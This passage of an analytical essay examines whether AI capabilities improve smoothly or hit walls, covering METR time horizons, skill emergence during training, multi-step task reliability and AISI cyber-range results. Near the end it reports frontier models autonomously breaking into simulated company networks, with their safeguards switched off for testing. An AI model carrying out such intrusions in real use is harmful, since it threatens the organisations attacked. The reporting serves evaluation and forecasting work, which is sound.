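*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) reversed the order of METR's steps. It first fitted the two-parameter IRT model, without using human times, to AI results on METR's original 170 tasks and on four other benchmarks, which cover software issues, machine-learning competitions, office work and cybersecurity. It then fitted a straight line relating the estimated difficulties of METR's tasks to the logarithm of human time. Each extra unit of difficulty went with 2.26 times as much human time, and the line explained 81% of the variation in log human time.

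The line converts difficulty into human time for tasks that nobody has timed. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, 92.3% of the converted times were within a factor of two of the time the first people to solve the challenge took. By this method, the horizon of the best models doubled about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven.

This is only partly independent support for METR's trend, although Liu and colleagues regard it as independent. The conversion relies on METR's human times, and the fit includes METR's tasks. Still, difficulties estimated purely from AI results line up fairly well with human time, which METR has to assume for its method.

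This approach suits the search for walls because researchers could use it to find a gap in AI results and measure its width in human time. A gap of three units, for example, would correspond to a factor of about 11.5, as between one-hour tasks and 11.5-hour tasks. But Liu and colleagues didn't look for gaps, and their straight line would not show the bend that Nguyen and Fithian found. If tasks of 2 to 30 minutes all have nearly the same difficulty, the line converts them all to nearly the same time. An R² of 0.81 is low enough to allow such a bend.

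Because their IRT model requires a single result for each pairing of AI model and task, they counted a METR task as solved if at least half of the runs succeeded. This loses little information when most sets of runs agree completely. They also removed the Cybench tasks that no model had solved, which matters more because any wall that models haven't crossed yet would be among those tasks.

They also found that success fell more steeply with human time on METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified than on the machine-learning competitions and GDPval, the office-work benchmark. Thresholds may be wider in office work, but a language model graded the GDPval answers, and random grading mistakes would also flatten the curve.

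### How much errors in the human times matter

The human times are imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts by people fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carries this uncertainty through the whole calculation and also accounts for the failed human attempts that METR leaves out.

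The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A constant error in the human times doesn't change the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length does. If every human time is half what it should be, every horizon is too, and the number of doublings between two models stays the same. Suppose instead that METR timed its one-hour tasks correctly, but its eight-hour tasks would take a typical professional 16 hours, because METR gave the hardest tasks to unusually strong engineers. A model family that seems to go from one hour to eight, or three doublings, has really gone through four. If that took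 a year, the true doubling time is three months instead of four. ErnestScribbler says this bias could change the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data to test it.

A robust doubling time is also an average over the whole trend, so we can infer little from it about any one stretch. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes hardly affects it, and a modest steep stretch might not either.

Estimates for individual models are very uncertain among the most capable ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. She explains that the test has few very long tasks, that their human times are more often guesses than those of shorter tasks, and that the best models could already do nearly all the tasks. The interval covers 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. Comparisons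 between models should be somewhat more precise, because the models attempt the same tasks and their estimates share some of the error. Even so, a standstill of several months at the frontier would have been hard to detect.

The past trend does not settle what comes next. Moss used Bayesian item response theory to fit four plausible statistical models to METR's data. The models fit the existing results about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

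### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR published a new version of its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon, the length of task models can finish, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

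There is no obvious steep stretch between a day and a week, at least for tasks with checkable answers. This is some evidence for the explanation based on many small thresholds, but most of the new human times are estimates. If experts estimate 40 hours both for tasks that take 20 and for tasks that take 80, their estimates would badly blur any steep stretch between the two. Experts may also judge length partly by how difficult a task looks, which would make difficulty and human time seem more closely related than they are.

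Models do worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to grade philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people, and to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. METR's own ratings seem less harsh, since they put newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

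Models show a similar shortfall on everyday work. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Faisal also describes a comparison by the investor Ramez Naam, who put the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Figures extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as high, respectively. If horizons on real work were growing as fast as METR's, they would be about a year and a half behind.

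One explanation is that the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI depends on the kind of work. A two-hour task with vague goals may be as hard for AI as a two-week task that comes with automatic tests. Research on other kinds of task supports this. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success in understanding videos, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of jobs. A curve fitted to software tasks therefore can't be relied on for other kinds of work.

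Judgement could still be a wall that task length doesn't capture. Models improved from "clearly below" to "borderline above" within a year, which suggests that they aren't completely stuck. But a handful of tasks and a verbal scale can't show whether models are improving steadily or have just got past an obstacle. To find out, METR would need many judgement tasks of graded difficulty, with reliable scores for each. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

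## How single skills appear as models are trained

Most of the evidence so far comes from finished models. Some developers also publish *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at intervals during training, which researchers can use to see when the model learned a particular skill. In small language models, many skills appear suddenly while average performance improves smoothly, which is what many small thresholds would produce.

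### Skills learned whole, the most useful first

A language model is trained to predict the next token of a text. Its *loss* is a penalty that grows as it gives less probability to the token that actually came next. As developers add parameters or data, the average loss falls along a regular curve called a power law. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this curve is the sum of many sudden drops.

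Their model makes three assumptions. Knowledge and skills come in indivisible pieces, and a network either has a piece or doesn't. Networks learn the most useful pieces first. And the frequencies follow a power law, so the share of predictions that call for the kth most common skill is

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes all the shares add up to 1. Suppose the loss is a on predictions whose skill the network has and b on the others. After it has learned n skills,

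Loss = a × (p_1 + … + p_n) + b × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + (b − a) × n^−α / (α × ζ(α+1))

The table shows this for α = 1, a = 0 and b = 1, so the loss is the share of predictions that require a missing skill. The last column assumes that a network needs 100 examples of a skill to learn it.

| Skills learned | Share of predictions that call for the latest skill | Loss | Training examples needed |
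|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.39 | 160 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.058 | 16,000 |
| 100 | 0.006% | 0.0060 | 1.6 million |
| 1,000 | 0.00006% | 0.00061 | 160 million |

In the long run, a model with ten times as many skills has about a tenth of the loss. The model learns each skill in one jump, but the 100th removes only 1% of the remaining loss, too little to see on a chart. Each new skill also requires a smaller proportional increase in data. The second takes four times as much data as the first, while the 100th takes only 2% more than the 99th.

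Real losses fall much more slowly. For Pythia, a family of open language models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083, so a model ten times as large has a loss about 17% lower. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, this exponent equals α.

The third assumption rules out walls, because skill frequencies that follow a power law have no large gaps between them. If the 101st skill were a thousand times rarer than the 100th, a network would need about a thousand times as much data to learn anything more, and the loss would stay flat until then. So the quantization model explains how small thresholds can add up to a smooth curve, but it assumes that the thresholds are small and closely spaced.

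Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task made of 500 puzzles. Solving a puzzle means determining whether the number of ones at three particular places in a 100-bit string is odd or even, and some puzzles appear much more often than others. Small networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The mechanism therefore works when the data have this structure.

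It is less clear whether ordinary text has that structure. When Michaud and colleagues tested Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several. They suggest that most predictions draw on several skills, but concede that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

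"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also tried to identify individual skills by grouping tokens that seemed to use the same parts of the smallest model. Group sizes fell off as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, while the theory predicted 1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the result is consistent with the theory but is only a weak test of it.

### When skills depend on one another

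The original model treats skills as independent and orders them by frequency alone. Later work has changed both parts of this.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two odd-or-even puzzles, one of them ten times rarer than the other. The rarer one took only about twice as long to learn, and the network began to improve quickly on it just as it finished learning the common one. They explain this by suggesting that skills compete. In a simplified version of the training algorithm, every parameter moves a fixed distance at each step, and the skill with the strongest signal determines the direction of nearly all the moves. Once the network has learned that skill, the next one determines their direction instead. Under these conditions, a very rare skill is a much smaller obstacle than its frequency suggests, and the thousandfold wait above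 would be an overestimate.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, let skills build on one another:

Time to learn a skill ∝ conditional complexity / demand

Demand is the share of examples that require the skill. Conditional complexity is how hard the skill is to learn given what the network can already do. For instance, computing the eighth power of a number is hard to learn directly, but much easier for a network that has learned to square, because it only has to square three times in a row.

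A wall can occur when many skills depend on the same prerequisite. Suppose ten skills each appear in a separate 1% of the examples, and all ten build on one prerequisite, so the demand for the prerequisite is 10%. If its complexity is 50, it takes 500 units of time to learn. Once the model has learned it, each of the ten skills has a complexity of only 0.1 and takes 10 units. An observer would see no progress for 500 units, and then see all ten skills appear within the next 100.

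The same example suggests why such walls might be uncommon in ordinary training. The prerequisite is needed ten times as often as any one of the skills that build on it, so the more skills depend on a prerequisite, the more strongly training favors learning it. This only helps with skills that are already useful for predicting the training data, and a complex enough prerequisite would still take a long time to learn.

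Minniti and colleagues tested their theory on more odd-or-even puzzles, some of which combined simpler ones. In a set of 64 separate puzzles, the loss on each one dropped sharply, while the average loss took about 23 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical puzzle. In a second set, each task had one part of its own and one that it shared with other tasks. On the task they highlight, the loss fell to an intermediate level when the network learned the task's own part, stayed there for a while, and fell again when the network learned the shared part.

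### Sudden gains at random times

The quantization model predicts that skills will appear suddenly in real language models too. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for this in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They had ten training runs for each size, with different random seeds, and 154 checkpoints from each run.

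In one task, the model reads the digits 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and should continue with 9. The probability it assigned to the right answer stayed very low for a long time, then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. For most of training, consecutive checkpoints are less than 1% of the run apart. The scoring rule did not create the jump, because the score is a probability rather than a pass or fail.

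Runs of the same size made the jump at very different times. Some runs of the smaller models never made it, while all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average. The pattern was similar for three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people is being given something.

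Baherwani and colleagues then examined what had changed inside the models. Language models of this type have many *attention heads*, each controlling how much the model draws on each earlier token. Before the jump, the heads that mattered for the digit task spread their attention almost evenly. After it, one head attended to the previous token and another to the token that the model had to copy.

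To test whether these patterns caused the jump, the researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the preceding checkpoint, changing nothing else. The skill appeared, along with most of the gain in performance. This is good evidence that the threshold was small, because the earlier checkpoint had lacked very little.

The evidence is narrow because each test used a single prompt, and the researchers picked the heads that most affected it. When they tried several prompts for the copying task, a model learned to answer them at different times. The important heads for two prompts overlapped by about 23% on average, compared with about 5% for heads chosen at random. Learning even a simple skill like copying may therefore involve crossing several thresholds.

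The same mechanism can also produce something much more like a wall. In an artificial task where the right attention pattern was known, a network learned any pattern over 8 positions. With 32 positions, it made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps except on the simplest patterns. In a second task, networks made no progress once the sequences were long enough, but learned almost immediately when the researchers steered the attention heads towards the right pattern. The MLP-Mixer, a network with a different design, still made progress on the first task at 32 positions, where the other designs got stuck.

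So whether something is a wall can depend on how the network works as well as on the task. An obstacle that stopped every earlier model may become easy to pass with a new design or training method. But these networks were tiny and trained for a short time, so we can't tell from them how often this happens in large ones.

#### All-or-nothing results across training runs

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in grammar when they trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted two rules, a correct one based on sentence structure and a wrong one based on word order. On test sentences where the rules give different answers, a model scores 100% if it always follows the correct rule and 0% if it always follows the wrong one.

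Most of the 80 runs with three-layer models scored around 70%, so they didn't apply either rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%, which means the larger models applied one rule consistently, but which rule they learned depended on chance.

In the Qwen experiment, the 80 versions of the model also fell into separate groups when Zhao and colleagues measured their loss on MMLU questions, but the versions' overall training losses formed a single smooth hump. Developers watch training loss most closely, yet of two models with nearly the same training loss, one can have a particular skill that the other lacks completely.

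A benchmark's total score can be predictable even if chance affects which skills a model learns. Suppose a benchmark tests 1,000 independent skills, and models of a certain size have a 30% chance of learning each one. Different training runs would then score 30%, give or take about 1.4 points. If all 1,000 skills instead depended on one prerequisite that each run had a 30% chance of learning, most runs would score 0% and the rest could score up to 100%. Comparing the scores of several models of the same size is therefore a useful test for walls, but it is far too expensive for the largest models.

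### Breakthroughs that the average loss hides

Baherwani, Zhao and their colleagues chose which skills to study. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for sudden improvements without deciding beforehand which skills to check.

Researchers trained a model with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers, and every 20 steps they recorded its loss on each digit of 1,250 answers. Digits whose losses drop at the same time probably rely on the same skill, so they grouped digits with similar loss curves. This separated the digits by position, but it didn't pick out carrying, such as moving the 1 from 7 + 5 = 12 to the next column. A digit that needs a carry also relies on the skill for its position, so its curve reflects both skills.

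The researchers therefore split every change in loss into parts, one for each of several directions in which training had moved the model's parameters. Along one direction, a group made up mostly of carries improved suddenly. The purest group was 97% carries, compared with 51% for the purest group based on ordinary loss curves. About 36% of the new groups, but none of those based on ordinary curves, had their sharpest turn after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat.

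These percentages probably exaggerate the difference. The method makes a new set of groups for each direction, so it has more chances to find a pure group. Every curve also has a sharpest turn, even if it is slight. The carrying result is still fairly convincing, because the researchers knew which digits needed a carry and the method did not use that information.

Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied the method to a model with 40 million parameters that they trained on Wikipedia. They found groups such as the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Here they chose the labels partly by hand, so it is harder to be sure that each group is one skill.

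### Steady ability over a wide range of training compute

If models gain many skills in separate jumps, a measure of their overall ability should rise steadily with training compute. *Item Response Scaling Laws* reports the largest test of this, with 6,612 checkpoints, 37,682 questions and 10 multiple-choice benchmarks. The checkpoints came from models in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with a set of models for each of 25 training-data mixtures.

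They estimated an ability for each checkpoint on each benchmark, using the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Estimated ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

Ability ≈ slope × log(training compute) + constant

On this line, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of ability. The largest models were 250 times the size of the smallest, so if data grew in proportion, compute varied by a factor of about 60,000.

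This is evidence against large walls within that range. If most of a benchmark's questions depended on a skill that took 100 times as much compute as the steps before it, ability would stay nearly flat over two tenfold increases in compute and then rise sharply. A different link function might bend the line or change its slope, but it would not remove that flat stretch. The result therefore doesn't depend much on the choice of units, which was the main problem with the capability indexes.

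The model sizes Baherwani and colleagues studied fall within the same range. Together, the two results look very much like many small thresholds, with single skills arriving abruptly and at random times while ability on whole benchmarks rises steadily. The results come from different families of models, so seeing both in one family would be better evidence.

A second result is weaker evidence against walls between easy and hard questions than it seems. The researchers estimated each model's ability from the easier half of a benchmark and used it to predict performance on the harder half. The predictions were good, and abilities measured on ARC Easy, a set of easy science questions, also predicted results on the harder ARC Challenge. But the researchers had already estimated the difficulty of the hard questions from other models of the same sizes. A wall between the easy and hard questions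 would have raised those estimates, and the predictions could still have been accurate.

The use of probabilities is another limitation. As a small model gets better at language in general, it may give more probability to the right answer long before it can work the answer out. The line could therefore stay straight even if there were a wall between those two stages. The straight line also means little on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where the method failed to predict which data mixture would work best, probably because the questions are so alike.

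The line can't reliably be extended to today's best AI agents, which are far larger than 1 billion parameters and carry out long tasks with tools, where one early error can spoil everything that follows. Developers also train these agents with reinforcement learning after they have learned to predict text. The models in this test learned only from text, and only the mixture of text varied. If getting past a wall requires a new training method, these models could not have done it, and the experiments could not have detected the wall.

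### Whether skills arrive in a stable order

If different models learn skills in the same order, an easier skill can signal that a harder one is coming, and precursor tasks for dangerous capabilities become more informative. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) call the idea of a shared order the implicit curriculum hypothesis. They tested it on ten open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

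Researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word in capitals or turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks. Most of the composite tasks combine simple ones, like turning "run" into "RUNNING". For each model, the researchers noted the first checkpoint at which it got more than 80% of a task right. Copying came first, followed by other simple operations on letters and words. Multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came late. Across the 45 pairs of models, the orders in which tasks reached this threshold had an average rank correlation of 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. Two models from the same developer, one trained mainly on code and the other on ordinary text, had a correlation of 0.87.

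This agreement may be partly an artefact of the researchers' decision to tie all the tasks a model never learned for last place. Suppose two models learn the same 50 of 100 tasks in unrelated orders, and neither learns the other 50. The rank correlation would still be about 0.86, just because both models failed to learn the same tasks. A correlation based only on tasks that both models learned would test the order better.

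When Liu and colleagues instead dated each task by when a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best score, the agreement fell to about 0.5. They argue that this measure is misleading because a weak model can reach a fraction of a poor score very early. That objection is fair, but the measure avoids most of the ties, so the lower figure may be closer to the true agreement in order.

The models usually learned a composite task no earlier than either of its parts (54 of 76 cases). In 19 cases they learned it before one of the parts, and in 3 they learned it before both. All three of these involved finding a first letter, and the simple version of that task used whole phrases such as "the cat went up the tree", which may be harder than the single words in the composite versions. Even so, almost 30% of cases were exceptions, which is a high rate for anyone who wants to rule out a complex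 skill because a model still lacks one of its parts.

Liu and colleagues also predicted a composite task's learning curve by comparing the model's internal representation of the task with those of other tasks whose curves they already knew. For most models, the predictions accounted for roughly 70% to 80% of the variation. But the researchers built each representation from prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the method can't forecast a skill that a model doesn't have yet.

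The order also depends on the training data. In one puzzle experiment, Minniti and colleagues varied how often a composite task appeared in the data relative to its component. Networks learned the component first when the two were about equally common, but usually learned the composite first when it was five times as common, probably by finding a direct shortcut. The models that Liu and colleagues tested were all trained on broad collections of text, which may be why they learned skills in similar orders. A model trained intensively on one complex task might learn it before its supposed precursors.

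Even if every model learned skills in the same order, we couldn't use that order to predict how much more compute each skill would take than the one before it. If skill B always comes next after skill A, the rank correlation is the same whether B takes 2% more compute than A or a thousand times as much.

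## Tasks in which every step must succeed

Many capabilities that worry developers, such as breaking into a company's network unaided, require a long series of steps. If a model has to get every step right, modest gains on each one can take it from nearly always failing the task to usually completing it. The change can look as if the model got past one large wall, even if no step was much harder than the others.

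### How gains on each step multiply

Suppose a task has N steps, a model completes each one with probability p, and a single failure ruins the attempt. If the steps are independent, the arithmetic is the same as for exact-match scoring of long answers:

Chance of completing the task = p^N

| Success per step | Log-odds per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 35% | 4% | 0.003% |
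| 95% | 2.9 | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 99% | 97% | 90% |

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For an item with a discrimination of 1, they equal ability minus difficulty. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% therefore takes 2.4 more units of ability, and this raises success on the 30-step task from 4% to 74%. For a single item with a discrimination of 1, ability would have to rise by about 4.2 units to raise success from 4% to 74%.

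There is a limit to how sharp this effect can get. Compared with a single step, the steepness of the whole task is

Steepness = N × (1 − p) / (1 − p^N)

In a task of 30 independent, equally hard steps, the log-odds of finishing rise faster than the log-odds of getting each step right. They rise 3.1 times as fast when the model gets 90% of steps right, but only 1.4 times as fast when it has an even chance of finishing. Making the task longer barely changes the second figure. Extra steps mostly make the task harder, and each doubling of their number adds about 0.7 to the per-step log-odds needed for the same chance of finishing. This would also explain why METR can treat each doubling of human time as an equal increase in difficulty. The per-step gains aren't all that small, since a model that goes from 90% to 99% makes a tenth as many errors.

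### Whether models fail at a constant rate

Steps in real tasks vary in length, and nobody agrees on how to count them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided this problem by assuming that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task:

Chance of success = 0.5^(task length / half-life)

The half-life is the same as the 50% time horizon. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured horizons of 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord found that the model's one-parameter curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. He took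 this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task.

He changed his mind in February 2026, after a new analysis of the same data allowed the failure rate to vary. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts that the rate falls for every model tested. The new formula raises the ratio of lengths to a power k:

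Chance of success = 0.5^((task length / horizon)^k)

A k of 1 gives the constant rate, and a lower k means the rate falls as the task goes on. AI agents have a k of about 0.6 and people about 0.37. The table compares these three values of k for a one-hour horizon.

| Task length | Constant rate | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
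| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

AI systems are therefore more likely to succeed at long tasks than a constant failure rate implies, and less likely to succeed at short ones. The estimates are most uncertain at very high reliability. METR's curve fits slightly better than this one, but the task length at which it predicts 99% success is about 20 times as long.

The failure rate can fall over time even if agents don't become more reliable as they go along, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of ten minutes and the other half ten hours, and the rate is constant within each task. Average success is then 47% on one-hour tasks and 25% on ten-hour tasks. A single constant rate that matched the one-hour result would predict less than 0.1% at ten hours. The average declines slowly because nearly all the ten-hour tasks that models complete are the easier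 ones. Ord raised this possibility in his first paper. METR's repeated runs support it, since they strongly agree with each other, and failures that struck at random each minute would produce many more mixed results.

### What happens after a mistake

The simple formula also assumes that a mistake is final. If a model gets a share e of steps wrong and recovers from a share r of those mistakes, the chance of completing the task becomes

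Chance of completing the task = (1 − e × (1 − r))^N

If a model gets 5% of steps wrong, it completes a 30-step task 21% of the time when it can't recover from mistakes, 34% when it recovers from 30% of them, and 74% when it recovers from 80%. Better recovery can therefore help as much as cutting the error rate from 5% to 1%.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent measurement, covering 2,518 runs of AI agents on software, computer-use and science tasks. People marked the first mistake in each run. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task 30.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of runs they never noticed the mistake. Software agents often missed their own errors but recovered anyway, because failing tests and error messages pointed to the problem. Computer-use agents more often noticed that something was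 wrong but stayed stuck.

Mistakes also came in clusters. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. Steps are therefore not independent, and multiplying average step accuracy underestimates the model's chance of finishing without a mistake. Suppose 10% of all steps are wrong and a wrong step makes the next one 12 times as likely to be wrong. A step that follows a correct one then fails only 4.8% of the time. The chance of getting through 30 steps without a mistake is about 22%, compared with 4% if the same number of mistakes were spread at random.

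*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports the opposite effect. Even when models had the plan and all the knowledge they needed, they became less accurate as the task went on, partly because earlier mistakes in their context made further ones more likely. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering had less of it. This is compatible with the falling failure rate in METR's data because METR compares different tasks, and differences in their difficulty can produce a falling rate even if agents get worse within each task.

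Agents often fail to act on evidence that they have made a mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. This doesn't show that the start of a task is especially risky, because the first of several mistakes tends to come early even when the error rate is constant. The sample also can't show how often agents recover, because it contains only failed runs.

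Models seem to get better at recovering from mistakes as they become more capable. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested six models on long tasks across several computer applications and found that those that succeeded more often from a clean start also recovered more often, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But recovery was still weak. High-level mistakes went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% were noticed only at the last step. Smaller models may have a lot of room to improve. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B later recovered from only about 19% of its wrong steps.

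If errors and recovery improve together, success rises faster than it would from either improvement alone. A model that gets 10% of steps wrong and recovers from 20% of its mistakes has an 8% chance of completing 30 steps. Halving the errors raises this to 29%, and also improving recovery to 60% raises it to 55%. Some of the improvement can also come from the software around the model. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saved copies of the agent's context and working environment, so that the agent could go back and try again with what it had learned. This raised success rates without changing the model.

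### One missing skill

A long task can also fail because of a single step. The table compares two invented models on a 30-step task. The first has an 85% chance of getting each step right. The second has a 99% chance on most steps but only a 1% chance on step 20, which needs a skill the model lacks.

| Steps completed | 85% on every step | Missing skill at step 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 | 20% of runs | 90% of runs |
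| At least 19 | 5% | 83% |
| At least 20 | 4% | 0.8% |
| All 30 | 0.8% | 0.7% |

A pass-or-fail score can't distinguish these models, since both almost always fail. Step-by-step scores can, because most of the second model's runs end at the same place. The useful number for each step is

Success at a step = runs that complete it / runs that reach it

If a new model is better in general, this ratio rises a little at every step. If it has gained the missing skill, the ratio rises sharply at step 20 and barely changes at the other steps, while the success rate on the whole task rises from 0.7% to 74%. The missing skill is a wall only if developers take unusually long to supply it. In the Qwen experiment, the missing skill was using an answer format, which the model learned with a little more practice.

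A model may stall at step 20 because the step is hard or because it has lost track of the task. Evaluators can check by starting it at step 20 with the first 19 steps done. If it then succeeds, the step itself wasn't the obstacle. They can also start it at step 21 to see whether any later steps would stop it.

### The UK's simulated company networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on long tasks of this type. Its *cyber ranges* are simulated networks that a model must break into and take over without human help. One, called The Last Ones, simulates the network of a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

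In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

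Here the partial scores showed progress before any model finished. A pass-or-fail chart would have stayed at zero until April, but the step counts showed that Opus 4.6, released in February, was getting halfway. They weren't enough to predict when a model would finish, because the remaining 16 steps could have been easier or much harder than the first 16.

If the runs followed the simple chain, with every step equally hard and each run ending at its first failure, a model averaging 16 steps should finish about 22% of the time, and one averaging 22 steps about 46%. The models actually finished 0% and 30% of their runs. Some of the later steps may be harder, but with 10 runs each, shortfalls that large would be fairly common by chance. Real runs also don't end at the first failure. The models could keep trying until they had used 100 million tokens, and they were still making progress at that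 limit.

GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that this result can't show whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to plan and keep going over a long attack. In April, Mythos Preview also got stuck on Cooling Tower, a second range that focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure was only weak evidence about its ability to attack the industrial systems. The newer version of the model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

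#### The jump on Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges, and in December 2026 it published results for the hardest, Zero Energy. This network has stronger security, and AISI didn't plant a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault.

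The conditions were easier than in a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had automated defences but no security team watching it. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, although they had no login details. The results can't show whether the models, starting from outside the network, could have got as far, or whether a security team would have caught them.

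Uniform gains could explain the jump, but they would have to be large. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 22% would fail all 12 about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 76% would succeed 11 times out of 11 about 5% of the time. So even if luck exaggerated the difference at both ends, the success rate probably rose from about 22% to at least 76%. In a chain of independent steps, the error rate per step would have to fall by a factor of about 5.5, regardless of the number of steps. If errors halved every four months, in line with the recent growth in time horizons, this would take about ten months. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about four months after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

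Other tests suggest that the new models did make unusually large gains. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several sets of tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 1.4 |

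Cutting errors by a factor of 5.5 is a gain of about 1.7 units per step, which is within this range. The comparison is rough because the tests differ and some of their tasks are also chains. Still, a broad improvement of the size Irregular measured could take a model from rarely solving a long task to nearly always solving it.

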